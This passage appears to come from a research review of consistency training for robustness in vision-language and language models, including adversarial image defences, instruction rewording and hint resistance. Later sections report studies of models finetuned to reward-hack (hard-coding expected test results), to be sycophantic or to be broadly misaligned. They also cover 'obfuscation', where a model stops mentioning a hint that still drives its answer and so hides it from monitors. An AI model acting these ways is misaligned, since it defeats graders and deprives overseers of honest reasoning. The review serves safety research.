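The ranking of the methods also depends on the training setup. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced TGA and reported that it had 23.84% higher accuracy than FARE under attack and 3.41% lower accuracy on clean images. In the 2026 comparison, FARE was more accurate under attack and the two were level on clean images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) points out that the original TGA experiments trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, which contains 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. It also notes that TeCoA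 improved when other researchers trained it with a stronger attack and a different optimiser. A result for one training set is therefore weak evidence about which objective is better.

Nie and colleagues also identified which parts of the network provide the protection. They replaced the parts of the original CLIP with those of the FARE encoder one after another, starting at the input. Replacing the first layer alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects. Also replacing the attention module in the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, close to its maximum. FARE's first layer weakens fine detail, where small adversarial perturbations mostly lie. The output of its attention module varied little with the input. The module's outputs for an ordinary photograph and a blank white image had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37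 in the original CLIP.

Replacing the deeper layers in addition to the early ones reduced both robustness and clean accuracy on Flowers102, a dataset not used in training. The early layers had learned features that transfer to new images, but the deeper layers had adapted too closely to ImageNet.

### A robust encoder inside a larger model

Many models that generate text about images combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model that takes the encoder's vectors as input. *Robust CLIP* reports that replacing the encoder with the FARE version makes such models robust to attacked images without retraining the language model.

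The form of FARE's loss explains why this can work. Suppose training keeps every attacked vector within a distance r of the original clean one, and that the language model's output changes by at most K times any change in the vector it reads. Then

‖ h( f(x + δ) ) − h( f₀(x) ) ‖ ≤ K · r

where h is the language model. The bound applies to any task, because the language model still receives roughly the vectors it learned to read. TeCoA offers no such bound, since it controls only how an image's vector compares with the text vectors of its labels. The argument has limits, however. K may be very large for a language model. Models such as LLaVA also read a separate vector for each patch of the image, and a loss on a single summary vector would not directly constrain those.

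Nie and colleagues tested the same encoder on retrieval, in this case finding the right caption for each photograph in the Flickr30k collection. The original CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 86.0% of clean photographs and 0.1% of attacked ones. With FARE, the figures were 78.3% and 77.3%. The protection therefore extended from classification to retrieval, though accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 8 points.

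One test used LLaVA, a full image-and-text model, with R-Adapt+ instead of FARE. The attack was designed to make LLaVA misidentify an object and could change colour values by up to 16 levels. The table shows the percentage of cases in which LLaVA still identified the original object, for different perturbation limits during training.

| Defence | Captions | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 22.6 |
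| R-Adapt+, trained at 4/255 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
| R-Adapt+, trained at 8/255 | 64.3 | 61.9 |
| R-Adapt+, trained at 16/255 | 85.3 | 79.4 |

A defence learned on image classification can therefore work inside a model that generates text. How well it worked depended heavily on how closely the training matched the attack. The version trained on perturbations a quarter the size of the attack's recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. R-Adapt+, unlike FARE, learns from labels, so these figures don't show how well FARE would work in the same model.

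Replacing the image encoder also leaves text input unprotected, because a typed jailbreak never passes through the encoder. *Robust CLIP* acknowledges that its protection covers only images, and it leaves open how the new encoder affects the larger model's ability to follow instructions.

### Reworded instructions in models that see

Consistency training on a model that accepts images can leave the images unchanged. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, studied a side effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Models trained this way on questions about images scored higher, but lost some of the gain when the instruction was reworded.

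Their method, PIRL, divides the prompt into an image, a question and an instruction about the answer's format. It perturbs only the instruction. At each step, an adversary shifts the numerical vectors that represent the instruction's tokens, within a fixed radius, to lower the model's expected reward. This gives text the kind of size limit that images have, although the shifted vectors need not correspond to any real words. The consistency penalty is the KL divergence from the perturbed to the clean predictions, averaged over the T tokens of the response:

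L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | perturbed, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | clean, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

On-policy consistency training (OPCT) also uses this direction, but PIRL takes its clean predictions from the current model instead of a frozen teacher. The penalty's gradient changes only the response to the perturbed prompt. PIRL also rewards correct answers, gives a smaller reward for wrong answers in the right format, and penalises responses in which the checker cannot find an answer. It trains on five wordings of the instruction.

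Tang and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 15 instruction templates. They used four benchmarks that they class as in-distribution and three they class as out-of-distribution, such as physics olympiad problems for a model trained on school mathematics and science. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy when the wording changed, calculated from their results for each benchmark.

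| Model | Training | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Standard RLVR | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLVR with five wordings | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PIRL | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard RLVR | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RLVR with five wordings | −1.1 | −0.6 |
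| Qwen3-VL-8B | PIRL | −0.1 | −1.1 |

PIRL nearly removed the loss on in-distribution benchmarks for both models. Its results on out-of-distribution benchmarks were mixed. For the newer Qwen3 model, it did no better than training with five wordings. The models were already fairly stable under rewording before reinforcement learning, so PIRL mainly prevents a weakness that this training introduced.

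The experiments also don't isolate the consistency penalty. When exam questions were reworded, standard RLVR lost 2.3 points, the version with five wordings and the new reward lost none, and the full method gained 0.6. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive and acknowledge that they haven't shown the adversary is necessary.

A harder test shows why the definition of "the same question" matters. Automatic changes to the inputs lowered accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, by 47 to 49 points for every model, trained or not. The changes turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. A model can understand both versions equally well and still lose the points it earned by choosing among four options.

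PIRL is evidence that the recipe transfers to models that accept images, but only for changes to the text input. The image stayed fixed during training, so the results in the table don't show whether the models became more robust to blurred or attacked images.

*Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) enforces agreement across changed images when the model is used instead of during training. For each question, the method answers several versions of the input and takes the most common answer as the target. It then updates the model's weights for a few steps so that all versions lead to that answer. The table shows results for Qwen2-VL as percentages.

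| Change to the input | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 65.8, 93.6 | 66.7, 72.1 |
| Image in another artistic style | 61.7, 99.1 | 21.1, 22.6 |
| Partly covered image | 34.6, 99.5 | 29.1, 30.4 |

On restyled images the model became almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so it now gives the same wrong answer to most of them. The rewording result is better, probably because the most common answer was right more often to begin with. Voting among answers can help only where the model usually interprets the image correctly. On LLaVA, supervised finetuning with correct answers raised accuracy on restyled images from 9.6% to 25.5%, while the test-time method raised it to 17.9%.

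### From typed prompts to pictures, speech and robots

Before testing whether training on typed hints carries over to photographed or spoken ones, researchers need to measure how much photographed and spoken hints affect the model without that training. Suppose a typed hint raises the chance of a wrong answer by 25 percentage points, but a photographed handwritten one raises it by only 5 because the model often can't read the handwriting. A low rate of wrong answers with photographed hints after training would then be very weak evidence that the training carried over.

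The mechanisms suggest that transfer to images will depend on what the picture contains. If a model represents "I think it's B" in a photograph much as it represents the same words typed, training on typed hints could weaken the later steps that both share. Pixel noise optimised by an attacker contains no readable suggestion, so training a model to disregard suggestions may not protect against it. FARE should have the opposite strengths, because its early layers weaken fine detail but large handwritten letters would still reach the language model intact.

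Xhonneux and colleagues trained language models on perturbed vectors that need not match any word. An image encoder also gives a language model such vectors, so this training might protect against attacks through images too. One could test this by applying the training to the language model inside an image-and-text system, then attacking the system through the image.

Speech combines both cases, since a recording has a continuous waveform and also contains words. *AnchorPrompt* applies consistency training to audio, with noise and masking as the perturbations. However, a test with background noise measures robustness to noise but not resistance to a spoken hint.

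Consistency training assumes that the perturbation should not change the response, which is harder to satisfy for a robot. A change in lighting should leave the robot's movement the same, but if a cup is a few centimetres further left, the arm has to move further left too, and training it to ignore the shift would make it miss the cup. Each movement also changes what the camera sees next, so small differences between the robot's movements on clean and perturbed inputs can add up over a task. A test would have to measure whether the robot completes tasks under changed conditions, because it could fail even if its individual movements matched almost perfectly.

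## When does consistency training make a model worse?

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to perturbed inputs as it does to clean ones, so it makes the model worse if the clean response is bad or if the added context should have changed the response. It can also teach a model to stop mentioning a hint that still influences its answer.

### Models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani tested what happens when the starting model is bad. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and finetuned them to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave 108 misbehaving models:

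- Reward hacking: the model games the grading of a task, for instance by hard-coding the results that a test expects.
- Emergent misalignment: after finetuning on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

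They then applied seven consistency methods. Only bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT) use pairs of clean and perturbed inputs. The other five have the model generate its own training labels. One keeps the most confident of three answers, and another has a separate ranking model choose among answers produced by different sampling procedures. A third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. A fourth has the model revise a draft, and a fifth has it score its own answer.

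The table gives the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, with the average change in percentage points in brackets, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Misbehaviour | Five label-generating methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% (−9.1) | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% (−1.8) | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
| Spurious correlation | 46% (−0.3) | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
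| Sycophancy | 24% (+4.2) | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, while sycophancy mostly rose. The label-generating methods reduced sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, which is fewer than half, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.26). ACT reduced it in 2 of 20, which is significantly fewer than half if the runs are independent. They may not be, because with five runs per model, the 20 runs cover only about four models.

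The large falls in reward hacking after BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, where guessing gives 25%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a hack. These accuracy figures are doubtful, because the paper's averages for the label-generating methods are about 52% in the breakdown by method but about 33% in the breakdown by base model.

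### Choosing among several answers

Africa and Mani also prove when choosing among a model's own answers makes misbehaviour more common. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are misaligned, and a method samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If misaligned answers always score highest, the chosen answer is misaligned whenever at least one of the three is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If they always score lowest, it is misaligned only when all three are:

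0.3³ ≈ 0.03

With eight samples, the figures are 94% and less than 0.01%.

The general result depends on η(s), the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the highest-scoring answer can't reduce misalignment, and neither can taking more samples. If η never rises, choosing that answer can't increase misalignment. If η is flat, the choice has no effect on misalignment, because the score carries no information about it.

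This proposition doesn't directly describe BCT, which doesn't choose among candidates. With one sample, the rate in the example stays at 30%. BCT's effect depends on how behaviour differs between the two prompts. If a model misbehaves on a share c of clean prompts and a share w of perturbed ones, fully successful training changes the rate on perturbed prompts by c − w. For example, that rate falls by 35 points if the model misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts and 40% of perturbed ones, but rises by 12 points if the shares are 90% and 78%.

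Selection doesn't explain most of the results for the other methods either. Africa and Mani measured η and found it nearly flat in most cases. For reward hacking on Llama-3.1-8B, they also varied the number of samples. The self-scoring method reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one sample and not at all with eight. The confidence method reduced it by 17.1% with one sample and 17.0% with eight.

Africa and Mani then tried finetuning on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as the selection methods did. Sycophancy changed by −0.7 points on average, which they take as evidence that selection is what makes it worse. This evidence is weak, because only 30% of these runs reduced sycophancy, which is no better than BCT's 35%.

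Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to distribution shift, meaning that the self-generated labels differ as a whole from the model's usual output. As evidence, they show that the source of the labels matters. The reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0% when half of the labels came from a Llama 8B model without the harmful finetuning, but shrank from 24.9% to 2.4% when half came from a 70B model. The paper's baseline for these figures is 22.8%, so they can't all be percentage points. But labels sampled exactly as the model normally answers would involve no shift, so the one-sample results probably depend on details such as the lower sampling temperature. Africa and Mani say that a complete causal explanation is still missing.

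### Why BCT reduced sycophancy in other studies

The experiments in which BCT reduced sycophancy differ from this one in almost every respect:

| | Chua and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues | Africa and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Ordinary chat models | Models finetuned to confirm users' answers |
| Clean prompt | A multiple-choice question | A request to solve an arithmetic problem |
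| Perturbed prompt | The same question with a hint | A message in which the user gives a wrong answer and asks whether it is right |
| Test | How often the model chooses the hinted option | Whether a judge model finds that the reply agrees with the user |

Africa and Mani attribute the conflict to differences in the starting models. Their models were already sycophantic, so the clean responses often contained the sycophancy that BCT was supposed to remove.

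Their example fits this explanation badly. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the perturbed prompt, the user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that copied its clean response would work out the answer, 7, and contradict the user, which should have reduced sycophancy.

Damage to the models could explain why it rose instead. A model that can no longer do the arithmetic has little to rely on except the user's answer. The training loss may have caused such damage. According to the paper's appendix, the loss compares predictions over the part that the two prompts share at the end, but these two prompts end in different words.

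Other studies provide better evidence that clean behaviour decides the outcome. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT to conditionally misaligned models that responded well to clean prompts, and it almost eliminated the misbehaviour. Africa and Mani's label-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it (−0.2 points) on the version already trained to be a helpful assistant. Measuring c and w on the sycophantic models before BCT would show directly whether their clean responses were the problem.

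### When the added context should change the answer

Suppose a parent asks whether porridge with honey is a good breakfast. A sensible reply is yes. If the parent adds that it is for an eight-month-old, the reply should be no, because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. Suppose the model warns against honey in 5% of replies without the child's age and 90% with it. If a designer treats the age as a perturbation, the KL divergence from the clean to the perturbed replies is

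0.05 · ln(0.05/0.90) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.10) ≈ 1.99 nats

This divergence is about ten times that in the earlier example of a hint towards B, and training would reduce it by removing the warning. No designer would include this pair on purpose, but a model trained to ignore many irrelevant personal remarks might also ignore the child's age.

Gupta and colleagues tested for this kind of over-invariance with hints. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. They took questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and added a hint towards either the correct answer or another wrong answer. Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong hints. The difference between the two reductions ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods, where a positive figure means that correct hints lost more influence.

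Including correct hints in the training data doesn't prevent this. Of the 1,213 training questions, 239 had a hint towards the correct answer. On 144 of those, Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the hint, so BCT trained it to reject a correct suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the model's resistance to hints in general.

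Whether the lost influence matters depends on how often users are right. In the training data, 80% of the hints were wrong, so ignoring them was a good policy. But if a user is right 80% of the time on questions where the model alone is right 60% of the time, a model that ignores the user loses up to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

The training can also make a model more susceptible to some hints. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved them to the end of the prompt, Llama followed wrong hints more often after BCT than before it.

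### Invariance against sensitivity

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the same conflict in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). A classifier is too sensitive if a small change to the image alters its prediction but not the true label, and too invariant if it keeps its prediction when a small change alters the true label. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, which an overly invariant classifier still reads as a 3.

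One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered images by hand within that limit until people read most of them as different digits. The guarantee still held, but the original labels were now mostly wrong, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images.

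The conflict arises because the size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether it changes the digit shown. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into a different digit. Some larger changes, such as a slight shift of the whole image, leave the digit the same. A classifier that resists only changes smaller than ε* can still fail on the shifted image, but if it also resists larger changes, it will keep the old label when the digit has changed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always ranks harmless changes as smaller than changes to the digit is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a measure could classify any image by its nearest labelled example.

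These classifiers used labels or certified bounds rather than consistency training, and the images were simple digits, but the argument also applies to text. Mentioning a child's age adds only a few words but reverses the answer about honey, while a jailbreak can add several hundred words that should not change the answer. Deciding which additions are irrelevant can therefore require knowing how to answer the question. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that data augmentation with realistic changes could reduce both kinds of error.

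Standard tests would miss over-invariance in a language model. Suppose two trained models both follow wrong hints 5% of the time. When a prompt contains a fact that should change the answer, one model updates 88% of the time and the other 30%. The two would have similar rates of biased reasoning and could score equally well on exam questions without added context. To tell them apart, testers need correct hints, valid corrections and pairs of prompts like those about honey. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much. They found little effect on instruction-following but say their tests were not exhaustive.

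### Hints that the model no longer mentions

A model's written reasoning can reveal that a hint influenced its answer, for example when the model writes that the user seems to prefer B. BCT's targets come from prompts without the hint, so they don't mention the hint, and training on them makes the model less likely to mention it. If the hint still affects the answer, anyone monitoring the reasoning loses a sign of that influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, call this obfuscation and propose rate matching to avoid it.

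Rate matching compares only how often the model gives the hinted answer. For each question, the training code samples 128 responses with the hint and 128 without it. Let p be the share that gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. T is 1 if a response gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. Each response to the hinted prompt receives the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

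If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that gives the hinted answer gets −0.21 and any other response gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Imran and colleagues used either BCT or rate matching to train Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer. They then used very difficult exam questions to test the models on that bias and five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained bias more than rate matching did. On the untrained biases, both methods helped Llama equally. With gpt-oss-20b, rate matching reduced the average effect of the untrained biases. BCT did not, mainly because it made the model more likely to stick with a wrong answer planted as its own earlier reply.

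Obfuscation was measured by the share of responses that mentioned the hint when the model switched to the hinted answer, with a lower share meaning more obfuscation. BCT substantially lowered this share for both models, on the trained bias and on average across the untrained ones. A control trained only on clean prompts showed no such drop. Rate matching didn't significantly lower the share on any untrained bias, though it did on the trained bias for gpt-oss-20b.

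Some of BCT's drop in how often the model mentions the hint could be an artefact. On difficult questions, a model sometimes switches to the hinted answer by chance, and it then has no reason to mention the hint. Suppose that before training, 30 switches come from the hint and 10 from chance, and the model mentions the hint in all 30, or 75% of the total. If training leaves 5 switches from the hint and 10 from chance, the share falls to 33%, even though the model still mentions the hint whenever it causes a switch. This artefact should affect rate matching too, but on biases Llama wasn't trained on, the two methods reduced switching equally and only BCT substantially reduced mentions. The artefact therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the methods.

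Rate matching doesn't prevent over-invariance, since it also reduced the influence of correct hints. It can also bias a model towards one answer letter. After Gupta and colleagues applied it to Gemma, the model answered D on 54% of questions without a hint. A model with this kind of bias seems less likely to follow hints towards other letters, and the bias accounted for much of rate matching's apparent advantage on untrained hints.

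### What the remedies can fix

The most direct way to deal with bad clean behaviour is to filter the clean responses, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks. This works if the model behaves well often enough to supply examples and someone can recognise a good response. Judging refusals is fairly easy, but filtering answers to exam questions requires the correct answers, so the method no longer has the advantage of needing no labels. If few clean responses are good, developers can take targets from a version of the model without the fault, as in the experiment with replaced labels. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy by other means before starting consistency training.

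Filtering doesn't solve over-invariance, because a good response to the clean prompt can still be wrong for the perturbed one. For example, "Yes, honey is fine" stops being a good answer if the parent adds in the perturbed prompt that the honey is for their baby.

Mixing in benign data, as several of these studies did, may limit over-refusal and the loss of general ability, but ordinary instructions don't teach a model which context matters. To teach that, the mixture would need examples in which added facts rightly change the answer, with targets written for the full prompt. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, which is a reason to include examples of both. Their own attempt to use targets that depended on whether the hint was correct failed, which suggests that such a mixture may not be enough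 when the prompt gives no evidence about whether a hint is right.

On-policy consistency training (OPCT) usually does less damage to general ability than BCT, but it has the same target, since the teacher still gets only the clean prompt. If that prompt omits the child's age, the teacher will give a warning about honey a low probability. OPCT also discourages remarks about the user's hint, so it could cause obfuscation too. Rate matching is also on-policy, but its reward doesn't directly discourage these remarks. Imran and colleagues compared rate matching only with BCT, so their results don't show whether OPCT causes obfuscation.

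Auditing after training can find faults that the other remedies miss, if the measurements are right. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score means more harmful compliance, but Africa and Mani treat the rise as an improvement in safety in one passage of their appendix. A similar mix-up probably explains the reported rise in jailbreak success after training against frustration. Reading a sample of the replies would catch such errors.

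Developers should also audit the model they intend to release rather than a smaller version of it. On Africa and Mani's 70B models, the label-generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, although they had reduced it in most runs on smaller models.
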